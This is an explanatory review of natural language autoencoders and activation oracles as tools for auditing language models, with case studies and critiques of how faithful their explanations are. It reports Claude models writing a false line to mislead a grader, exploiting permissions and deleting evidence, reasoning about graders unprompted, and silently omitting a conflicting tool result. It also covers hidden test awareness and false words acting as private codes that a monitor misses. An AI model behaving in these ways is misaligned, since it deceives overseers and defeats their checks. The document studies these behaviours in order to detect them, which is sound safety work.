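While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used NLAs to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the NLA's explanations repeatedly named the language of the reply well before the model began writing in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The user in the Russian conversation mentioned vodka, a possible cue, but "Russian" appeared in the explanations before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

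The explanations suggested that the model kept treating Russian as the user's real first language. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is good evidence for the cause and doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

It is less clear how much the NLA contributed. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) re-examined four published NLA case studies, including this one, and report that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Guessing a cause afterwards is easier than picking it out during an investigation, when many other explanations are open. Still, the case studies do not compare an investigator who has an NLA with one who has a good list of guesses, which is the comparison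 an auditor would want.

The other fault appeared when a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had set up the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflicting result. According to the NLA's text, the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and used that answer instead of the tool's.

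Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature from a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. In the graph, an "ends with 91" feature was active while the model read the problem, and this earlier result contributed more to the final answer than the tool's output did. The agreement is useful because the graph uses no text from the NLA, although the graph is also an estimate based on learned features.

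The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That reading seems fair, but the graph supports only the account of where 491 came from.

### Reasoning about a grader

A training task for Claude Mythos Preview prohibited macros (short pieces of code that expand into longer ones). The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. It wrote nothing to explain why. The NLA's text presented the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

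Bazzani and Mossing mention two other cases from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it did not have, used it, and removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless. During training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

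Anyone with the logs can confirm that Mythos Preview used the macro, wrote a false line and deleted the evidence. The intention to deceive is harder to establish. A person who read only the script would probably suspect the same motive, and the NLA's verbalizer, itself a language model, might generate that explanation from an activation that represents only the macro and the false line. Such a guess is harder in the Opus 4.8 cases, because nobody mentions grading in the conversation. But the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it may have learned to associate this kind of task with graders. In a toy version of the problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by editing the part of an NLA explanation about reward, which is some causal evidence that these explanations can capture what drives a model's behaviour.

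Anthropic has continued to use interpretability tools on questions like these. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic uses them to study the model's unspoken reasoning about graders, unspoken awareness of being tested, and unexpressed negative emotions. The card usually includes caveats about how far to trust the results. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, is much the same.

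### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test may be misleading if the model recognises it and behaves better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 randomly chosen tokens from the model's responses. A language model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and the researchers counted Opus 4.6 as aware in any transcript where at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 percent.

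To check the measure, the researchers made three changes that ought to raise or lower the model's suspicion:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The NLA measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 16 percent in a test of destructive coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. It was under 1 percent in ordinary Claude.ai conversations.
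- They altered the model's activations directly. Researchers had computed the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

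To get a rough noise floor, the researchers ran the method on transcripts of Anthropic staff working with Claude Code, a programming tool. It flagged 2 out of 50, or 4 percent. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation that scores 6 or 7 percent isn't clearly above the noise. The method also magnifies small errors, because it counts a transcript as aware if the judge flags just one of 50 explanations. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5 percent of transcripts. The 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified is much harder to explain as noise.

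The more serious objection is that the NLA may be tracking how artificial a prompt looks. Exam questions and invented dilemmas have a recognisable style, and a model can register that style without inferring that it is being tested. Some of the excerpts counted as awareness, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", fit this explanation well. So do the two flagged Claude Code transcripts, which were conversations about designing evaluations. The model would be expected to represent the idea of a test in those conversations, whether or not it inferred that it was being tested.

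The first and third manipulations cannot settle this, because real conversations and realistic rewrites both look less artificial and give the model less reason to suspect a test. Altering the activations is more informative because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers built the alteration from a prompt about being tested, so it may have added the topic of testing without changing what the model believed about its situation. Their best evidence against the objection is probably another control, which used real messages that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. The NLA measure was low on these too, even though such messages can resemble safety tests. Messages from real users who paste in exam questions would be a similar control for the SWE-bench result.

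The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test. The 50 sampled tokens covered only a small part of each response, and even tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion produced explanations that didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. Their results show that the NLA can pick up something related to testing that the model doesn't mention, but not that it is a belief. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness.

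### Tests closer to an auditor's work

Bazzani and Mossing designed three tests to resemble the questions an auditor might ask. The first concerns latent knowledge, which a model has but does not report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period and the essay writer's native language. They also asked the same questions with NLA explanations of a few activations in place of the text. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the explanations than from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might gain little from the NLA.

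The second test measures how well a judge can tell from the NLA's text whether a misleading hint caused a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When it chose the wrong answer, they asked again without the square to find out whether the hint was responsible. The scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Redesigning the NLA, for example by giving it more layers, did not raise them, although it did improve results on the book-period test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

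In the third test, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with some required information missing, and kept the runs in which it invented a fact without disclosing it. Some of the NLA's explanations contained phrases like "mock license records", and the judge wrongly found signs of fabrication in only about 1 percent of explanations from honest runs. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLA designs.

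It did help show where an auditor should look. Averaging the activations over a passage made the NLA better at revealing an invention, until the passage became longer than the invention. The same averaging made it worse at finding Taboo words, which appear mostly at the start of the model's reply.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The refused applicant would like to know whether the model would have approved her loan without the late payments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether reader models help answer questions like this. The lead researcher had also led the work on activation oracles, and the other three had worked on NLAs, so they had an interest in a positive result.

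CHIVE is an automated system designed to find unexpected behaviour in ordinary chats and investigate it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function named `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly described `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

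Each investigation produced claims that a specific edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In other runs, Claude could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

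None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both target models, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Using another Claude model to optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight did not help either. The tools did influence the answers, sometimes by revealing a useful association, but they misled the predictor or missed the relevant information often enough to cancel out the benefit.

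The NLA's text usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. It explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. This helps explain why planted secrets are easier to find. If a reader's explanation mentions "moon" when the conversation isn't about the moon, an auditor has an obvious lead. In the loan example, late payments are already in the application, so mentioning them in the explanation adds little.

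The test has limits. Anyone who can edit the prompt can get the answer without a reader, so the test is most informative about questions with clear answers. The predictor was also a strong model that could infer a lot from the transcript, but an auditor is likely to have such a model too. If a reader cannot improve on that model's predictions where the answer is known, there is less reason to trust the reader on motives and beliefs, where nobody can check.

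### Mathematics without written steps

A reader would be especially valuable if it could recover reasoning that the model never writes down. Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested for this in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?* They gave open models about 900 school competition problems and made them answer immediately, without writing out any working. Then they ran existing NLAs on the last token before each answer and had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the explanations.

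Most of the problems were too hard for the models, so the clearest results come from the 123 easiest. Gemma-3-27B got 45 of these right.

| What the NLA's text contained | Before correct answers | Before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among others or alone | 84% | 47% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% |
| At least a hint of steps that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% |
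| Something like a coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

The results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, but those for the smaller Qwen2.5 were much worse. The NLA was least informative about wrong answers, which are the ones an auditor would most want to understand. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers over the whole set, and only two explanations pointed with reasonable confidence to the mistake behind the answer.

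In one of the two, the problem asked for the smallest *n* such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561, and the NLA's text referred to Carmichael numbers, a rare kind of composite number, of which 561 is the smallest. Claude Opus easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, so the find is less striking than it looks. Hu and Greenblatt also tried editing irrelevant ideas out of explanations and altering Gemma's activations to match. This corrected the answer for 11 of the 65 problems they selected, while an alteration taken from a different problem corrected 10.

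The researchers could not rule out that the NLA was guessing the problem and the answer and then making up plausible steps between them. To see how well such guesses would score, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation explanations from the problem statement alone. The reconstructor usually rebuilt the activation less accurately from a single imitation than from the real explanation, but the best of ten imitations worked as well as the real one.

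The NLAs were also too imprecise to track small differences. Hu and Greenblatt varied the price in a problem about how many 24-cent cans of soup a person could buy for a dollar. The average activation across all the versions was closer to each original activation than the NLA's reconstruction was, so the fraction of variance explained was below zero. An NLA with this weakness might mention late payments in a loan application without reliably distinguishing two from five.

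These were relatively small models, and they may do little reasoning before they answer. They may also not have settled on an answer by the layer the NLA reads. Hu and Greenblatt regard NLAs as one of the most promising interpretability methods and would like to see the same tests run on the strongest models.

Activation oracles had similar trouble. When Hu and Greenblatt gave an oracle for Qwen3-8B the activations from the problem text, it wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer, even for problems that the target model got badly wrong. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an oracle was barely better than chance at predicting which of two answers a model was about to give. It predicted the next words in a model's written reasoning somewhat better than a language model that saw only the text. In a test on politically censored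 facts, though, it answered more readily without activations, presumably because it had already learned the facts in training.

### Which findings have outside support

In the planted-truth tests, researchers knew the answers because they had put them there. The audits of real models have more mixed support.

| Finding | Support from outside the reader | What still depends on the reader |
|---|---|---|
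| Opus 4.6 replied in Russian because of faulty training data | Researchers found matching examples in the data | That the model took the user for a Russian speaker |
| Opus 4.6 used its own answer instead of the tool's | An attribution graph | That the model noticed the discrepancy |
| Mythos Preview tried to mislead a grader and hide an exploit | Logs of the false line and the deleted evidence | That it meant to deceive |
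| Opus 4.8 reasoned about a grader | The task was part of training, but the conversation did not mention grading | That it was thinking about a grader at all |
| Opus 4.6 suspected tests without saying so | The measure moved in the expected direction under three manipulations | That this was a belief, and how common it was |

The best-supported findings are about causes that can be checked against other evidence, such as a file of training examples or an intermediate result in a calculation. There is much less evidence of this kind for intentions and beliefs, which safety auditors most want to know about. The sentence in the applicant's letter is a claim about a cause, so the developer can test it with an edited application.

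## Whether a passing explanation is a true one

Editing the application checks an explanation against the model's behaviour. An NLA also has a built-in check, the reconstruction test, which scores every explanation without rerunning the loan model. Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The developer could print that score beside the sentence about late payments in the applicant's letter, but the score may mean less than she would assume, because an explanation can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about it.

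### Three things an explanation can do

Suppose the explanation is that the activation comes from a loan application with two late payments, and that the late payments are leading the model to refuse. This may be specific enough to identify the activation among thousands of others. It may also be an accurate description, if the activation does contain information about two late payments. And it may be right about the activation's effect, if that information does lead to the refusal.

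An explanation can pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation contains or causes. If it mentioned three late payments instead of two, it would probably still pick out the right activation. The activation can also contain the late payments while the later layers don't use them and the model refuses the loan because of the applicant's income. The explanation would then mislead the applicant, who mostly wants to know why the loan was refused. An explanation is faithful only if its claims about both the activation's contents and its effects are true.

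### How a false sentence can pass

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction test rewards an explanation only for picking out the activation. Their argument has three premises:

- To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs enough information to tell which activation it is. It does not need to know what the activation does.
- A false clause can provide that information as well as a true one, if both lead the reconstructor to the same list of numbers.
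- The score depends only on the distance between the rebuilt activation and the original, so it is the same in both cases.

It follows that a good score does not show that an explanation is faithful.

They give the example of an explanation that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the apologetic words alone. In that case, deleting the clause about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

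One could object that the clause about bad news probably does improve the reconstruction, because activations contain information about what a model is going to write, and a true description may be the easiest way to convey it. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a clause can help, but they argue that a false clause would get the same score if it changed the reconstruction in the same way. Their argument shows that a passing explanation can be false, but not how often this happens. If true clauses nearly always produced better reconstructions than false ones, the score would still be useful evidence.

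The score cannot confirm a causal claim about what later layers do with an activation, however accurate the reconstruction is, because the reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Suppose the developer retrained the later layers so that late payments no longer affected the decision. The activation from the application would stay the same, and so would its explanation and score, but the claim that the late payments led to the refusal would now be false.

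### Texas, California and Sacramento

The intervention test checks for causation directly. Researchers change the state an explanation describes and see whether the target model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

Šekrst and Geld take their main example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The graph alone provided only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. The researchers then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played no part in finding the capital, the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

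The original state could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State". Both pick out Texas. Suppose a reconstructor recovers only what the two descriptions have in common, so both get the same score. The first shows how the model could get from Dallas to Austin, but the second doesn't show why Texas came up. Šekrst and Geld say this is an idealisation, because a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not reconstruct it equally well. Neither phrase is false, so the example shows that the score can miss what makes a description explanatory, while the case of the apologetic words concerns falsehood.

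Intervention tests have drawbacks too. To draw the graph, the researchers had to train a replacement model to imitate Haiku's computation with parts that people can inspect, and the features they swapped belonged to this replacement. However, the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku itself, so a badly wrong replacement would probably have predicted effects that never appeared. Tracing each prompt also takes a lot of human work, so nobody could do it for every answer a commercial model gives. The reconstruction test is attractive largely because it avoids that work.

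### Trademark or copyright

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï measured how well reconstruction separates true explanations from false ones. The experiment used one released NLA, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 40 conversations between people and chatbots. For each conversation, Denamganaï compared the NLA's explanation with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each text, and the test selected the text whose rebuilt activation was closest in direction to the original. This set-up favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

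When the alternatives were explanations of other conversations, the right explanation won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model rewrite each explanation to make one claim false. One rewrite changed only "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model threw out rewrites that had not changed the meaning, such as one that replaced "benefits" with "advantages", which left usable rewrites for 35 conversations. Against these, the original explanation won only 60.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

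The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from 47 to 73. So the reconstructor may have had no ability to detect the false claim, but there are signs that it had a modest ability. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without ensuring that the claim became false, the original won between 48 and 51 percent of the time in all six versions of the test. Denamganaï had expected the fluent false rivals to be harder to reject than these swaps, but they were slightly easier.

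Even so, a false claim barely changed the reconstruction. The angle between the real activation and the one rebuilt from an ordinary explanation was already about 22 degrees. Making one claim false added 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly rewording the explanation while keeping every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. Substituting an explanation of a different conversation added nearly 24 degrees. A developer who used the score to choose between two versions of an explanation would therefore often choose a false one in the NLA's usual style over a true one in a different style.

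The 60.2 percent result rests on Denamganaï's assumption, made without checking, that the NLA's original explanation was true. NLAs make many factual errors, so in some comparisons both claims may have been false. Any judge could only guess in those cases, which would pull the result towards 50 percent. The experiment also tested only claims about the text of the conversation, not claims about what the model planned or intended. The reconstructor might do better or worse on those. Still, the score performs poorly on facts that anyone could check against the transcript, so there is little reason to trust it on intentions.

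Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that tests the argument on whole explanations. They warm-started one NLA on implausible explanations and another in the standard way, then trained both as usual. The first reached a reconstruction score (FVE) of 0.68, against 0.70 for the second. A language-model judge found only 0.7 percent of the first NLA's claims plausible, against 7.6 percent of the second's. Plausibility is a loose substitute for truth, and nobody seems to have checked the judge's accuracy. But the similar reconstruction scores are what one would expect if explanations full of wrong claims can identify activations almost as well as better ones.

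### Claims the score does not depend on

An auditor would also like to know which sentences in an explanation the score supports. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined this claim by claim in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He first put the reconstruction score on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

*r* = (cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

Here *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, and *f* is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and activations they do not belong to. On ordinary web text, the NLA's explanations scored 0.84.

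A language model then changed 1,517 claims from the explanations one at a time, leaving the rest of the text as it was. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers *r* by more than a set threshold. Only 2.1 percent of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2 percent at 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10. One editing model often rewrote surrounding material too, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold, so Dingeto used a model whose edits were valid 99.3 percent of the time.

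Dingeto calls the 2 percent a lower bound because the test often misses information that is present. In a control, a similar measurement detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. So the activation may contain the fact a claim states even when changing the claim barely affects the reconstruction. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5 percent instead of 2.1. Even that could be too low, since specific details may be harder to detect than a topic. Still, the gap between a score of 0.84 and so few grounded claims is large.

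The other 98 percent of claims may still be true. A true claim can have no effect on the score, in which case the score is no evidence for or against it. Dingeto's other tests suggest that the score depends mostly on gist, the general meaning of the text. Paraphrased explanations kept 89 percent of the score, but explanations with their content words masked kept only 4 percent. Simple probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as gist. Much of the detail was probably never in the activation, so a better verbalizer could not have found it.

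Dingeto tried two methods of training the NLA to make more grounded claims. Both raised the measure they were trained on, but his separate audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had restructured its sentences, which changed what the training measure counted as a claim.

In the loan example, the score would support the claim that the text was a loan application with signs of poor credit. It would probably provide very little evidence about whether there were two late payments.

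### False words that carry information

Dingeto found a different problem in small models that he trained on made-up stories. Each story filled five slots in a template: a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He took the activation from between the third and fourth slots, so he knew exactly what it could contain. He then trained NLAs in the usual way and changed each claim in their explanations.

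In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later she juggled and found a bead. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94.

| Claim in the explanation | What the story says | Drop in the score when the claim changes |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | Forest | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
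| She finds a shell | Bead | 0.00 |

Three of the false claims affected the score more than the one true claim, which hardly mattered. "Paint" mattered most, although the activation came from before the story mentioned any activity. Training had evidently given these words a private meaning, so the reconstructor could use "paint" to recover something about the activation unrelated to painting.

Dingeto calls such words private codes, and they appeared in all five runs with standard training. He confirmed them by substituting a reconstructor that had never seen the NLA's explanations. The share of claims in the affected slots that were grounded fell from 53 to 89 percent with the original reconstructor to 8 to 23 percent with the new one, while true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims should have lost their effect too.

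These stories are far simpler than anything a chatbot handles, and the models that read them had only eight layers. But the stories do show that a private code can look like ordinary text, such as a sentence about a girl painting, in which an auditor would see nothing odd.

### Steering with an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the training objective does not require an explanation to describe what the activation contains. They base their case for NLAs on evidence from outside the objective, the most direct of which is a form of intervention test.

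They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation suggested that the model was planning to finish with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two rebuilt activations, Δ. Then they added it to the model's real activation at the end of the line:

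*h′* = *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number *α* sets the size of the change relative to the activation. When it was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method worked about half the time. Some of the failures were garbled, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn a word into a change that affects the target model in roughly the right way. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because adding anything related to mice might make the model write "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this problem and also tried a more demanding test, replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for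 the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the failure on Opus may come from reading the wrong layer. Even so, on Opus the edited explanation worked only when used to adjust the original activation, not to replace it.

In their second experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answer without naming the one they wanted. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the NLA's explanations, the model knew even numbers would earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations from the end of the formula, averaged the resulting changes over five explanations, and added the average to the activation at that point. The model then gave odd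 numbers more often than when they added a change in a random direction, and it always answered with a number.

The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it cannot simply have made the word "odd" more likely. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief that precedes the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the edit acts much like a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The model would respond to such a line whether the original activation held a belief, a copy of the instructions, or just a tendency to give a certain answer.

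Their reading seems closer to what the experiment supports. A useful control would make the same edit to an explanation of an activation unrelated to rewards. If the resulting change also made the model choose odd numbers, the experiment would show how well the reconstructor can put an idea into the model, not whether the idea was already there. The effect is also fragile. The size of the reward in the formula strongly affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through the public version of Opus 4.6.

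Steering still tests how the target model's own later layers respond, which the reconstruction score cannot do. But each experiment tests only one theme in an explanation that contains many other claims. In the loan example, the developer could change "late payments" to "payments on time" in the explanation and check whether the refusal became an approval. If it did, that would suggest that information about payments affects the decision, but it would not confirm that there were two late payments or anything else in the text.

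### Paraphrases and deletions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an NLA's explanations, translating them into French, or shuffling their bullet points barely lowers the FVE, and that the loss from such rewrites did not grow with training. Denamganaï got a similar result by having an outside model rewrite explanations. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as switching to the explanation of another conversation did. But about one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25 percent as far, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

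This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. It does not rule out the kind in Dingeto's stories, which consisted of false but ordinary statements. A paraphrase that puts Mia "at a market stall" keeps the false place, and a French translation would still have her painting. To find such codes, researchers need to test the explanations with a different reconstructor. Denamganaï mentions one such test, by Audrey Anurin, in which the reconstructor for one model was given explanations from another model's verbalizer. The explanations remained usable, but the switch lost the equivalent of 20 to 60 percent of what reinforcement learning had added. Some of that loss could come from differences between the models and some from private conventions.

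Another rewrite was less reassuring. The FVE fell substantially when a language model made the explanations more coherent, partly by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably say that this is not evidence of a code, because the rewrite removes information. But two contradictory claims cannot both be true, so if removing them made the reconstruction worse, the reconstructor probably got some of its information from false statements.

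The researchers tested the truth of explanations more directly by deleting claims one at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the checkable claims in explanations of ordinary text and judged each one against the text. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

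This experiment is the best reply to the view that the score has nothing to do with truth. Šekrst and Geld answer that closeness to the topic would produce this pattern, since true claims about a text tend to be close to its topic, false but related claims somewhat further away, and unrelated claims furthest. If so, a false claim should help as much as an equally relevant true one. Denamganaï's rival claims come close to testing this, because changing "trademark" to "copyright" barely changes the topic. The original still won slightly more often than chance, so truth may contribute a little beyond relevance, but the sample is too small to be sure.

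Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat with longer training, although it should fall if true claims help more than false ones. They deleted only claims about the text, and they say that the results do not extend to claims about the model's thinking.

Šekrst and Geld propose combining the two kinds of test. An auditor would change one clause in an explanation and measure whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the auditor would mark the clause as unverified. If it changed, the auditor would use the difference to steer the target model and check whether the model's behaviour changed as the clause implied. This is a sensible way to limit the number of resource-intensive tests, and the tools already exist. But if Dingeto's audit is typical, nearly all specific claims would be marked as unverified at the first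 step. The remaining clauses would still need a control like the one for the reward experiment, because a change built from a sentence can steer the model even if the sentence is false.

### Training the target model instead

Dingeto's own solution starts with the target model. If the important facts are always easy to read from its activations, an auditor can check an explanation with a probe without having to rely on the reconstruction score.

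Fitting a probe to a finished model is not enough, because the activation may not contain the fact and because the probe stops working if the model trains further. In Dingeto's experiments, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 additional training steps. The information was still there, but the model represented it differently. A correction calculated from pairs of old and new activations restored the probes in all nine cases he tried, without new labels. He also tried training the target model to bring its activations closer to the NLA's reconstructions, but this made matters worse because it removed whatever the reconstructions had left out.

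His method is called RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. While the target model trains, simple linear predictors try to read chosen content from one of its layers. Their errors count towards the model's own training loss:

total loss = *L*(language) + *w* · *L*(predictors)

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and the second measures how badly the predictors recover the chosen content. The weight *w* sets how much the second term matters. Since reducing the total requires doing well at both, training pushes the model to keep the content in a form that a linear predictor can recover. Dingeto then discards the predictors and fits new probes, because the originals might have adapted to the model in a way that no other probe could use.

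RECAP worked almost perfectly on the small story models. New probes recovered all the chosen content, newly trained NLAs stated it correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. The models' prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats.

Dingeto also applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 160 million weights. The chosen content was whether particular common words had appeared in the recent text. He reports the results as AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

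| Result on Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probes detecting the chosen words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Share of words stated by a new NLA that were in the text | 0.06 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Probe ranking the NLA's true claims above its false ones (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |

With 64 chosen words, the model's next-token loss rose by about 0.01 nats, so it gave the correct next token about 1 percent less probability on average. That increase is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, and the probability fell by 13 to 18 percent. The choice of training target also mattered. In one version with 512 words, the predictors reached a low loss by predicting "absent" every time, and new probes could not detect anything.

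The improvement was much greater for probes than for NLAs. More than half the words the NLA stated were still false, even though a probe could find the right ones in the same activation. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true statements closed the gap. Dingeto concludes that auditors should treat the explanation as a proposal and check it with a probe. He also tested explanations deliberately falsified in ways that kept their reconstruction scores high. The probe on the RECAP model still distinguished true claims from false ones, with an AUC of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51.

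These results are promising, but the method's largest test was on a model over 400 times smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, and many of the results come from a single training run. Developers would have to use RECAP during training, since it cannot be added to a model whose weights are fixed, and they would have to keep using it. When Dingeto trained the Pythia model further without the predictors, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps, but applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model.

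RECAP also covers only what an activation contains. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a fact can be easy to read from the activations but barely affect the output. A developer could train the loan model to keep late payments and nationality readable, and an auditor could then check whether an explanation described them correctly. The auditor would still need an intervention test to find out whether either caused the refusal. A regulator might also reasonably object to training a lending model to preserve an applicant's nationality in its activations, where it could influence the decision.

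## Whether the reader reports the model or its own guesses

A true explanation may still not be a report on the model, because readers are capable language models that can often infer a correct answer without finding it in the target model's state.

Suppose the applicant works for a shipping firm called Norhaven. The developer asks an activation oracle what the loan model makes of her employer, and the oracle answers that the firm is in financial trouble. The answer could have come from any of these sources:

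- **The target model's state.** The loan model learned in training that Norhaven was failing, and its activation holds that information.
- **Recovered text.** The application mentions that Norhaven has cut the applicant's hours. The oracle recovers those words from the activation and draws the conclusion itself, which is text inversion.
- **The reader's own knowledge.** The oracle's training data included news stories about Norhaven, so it only has to recognise the name.

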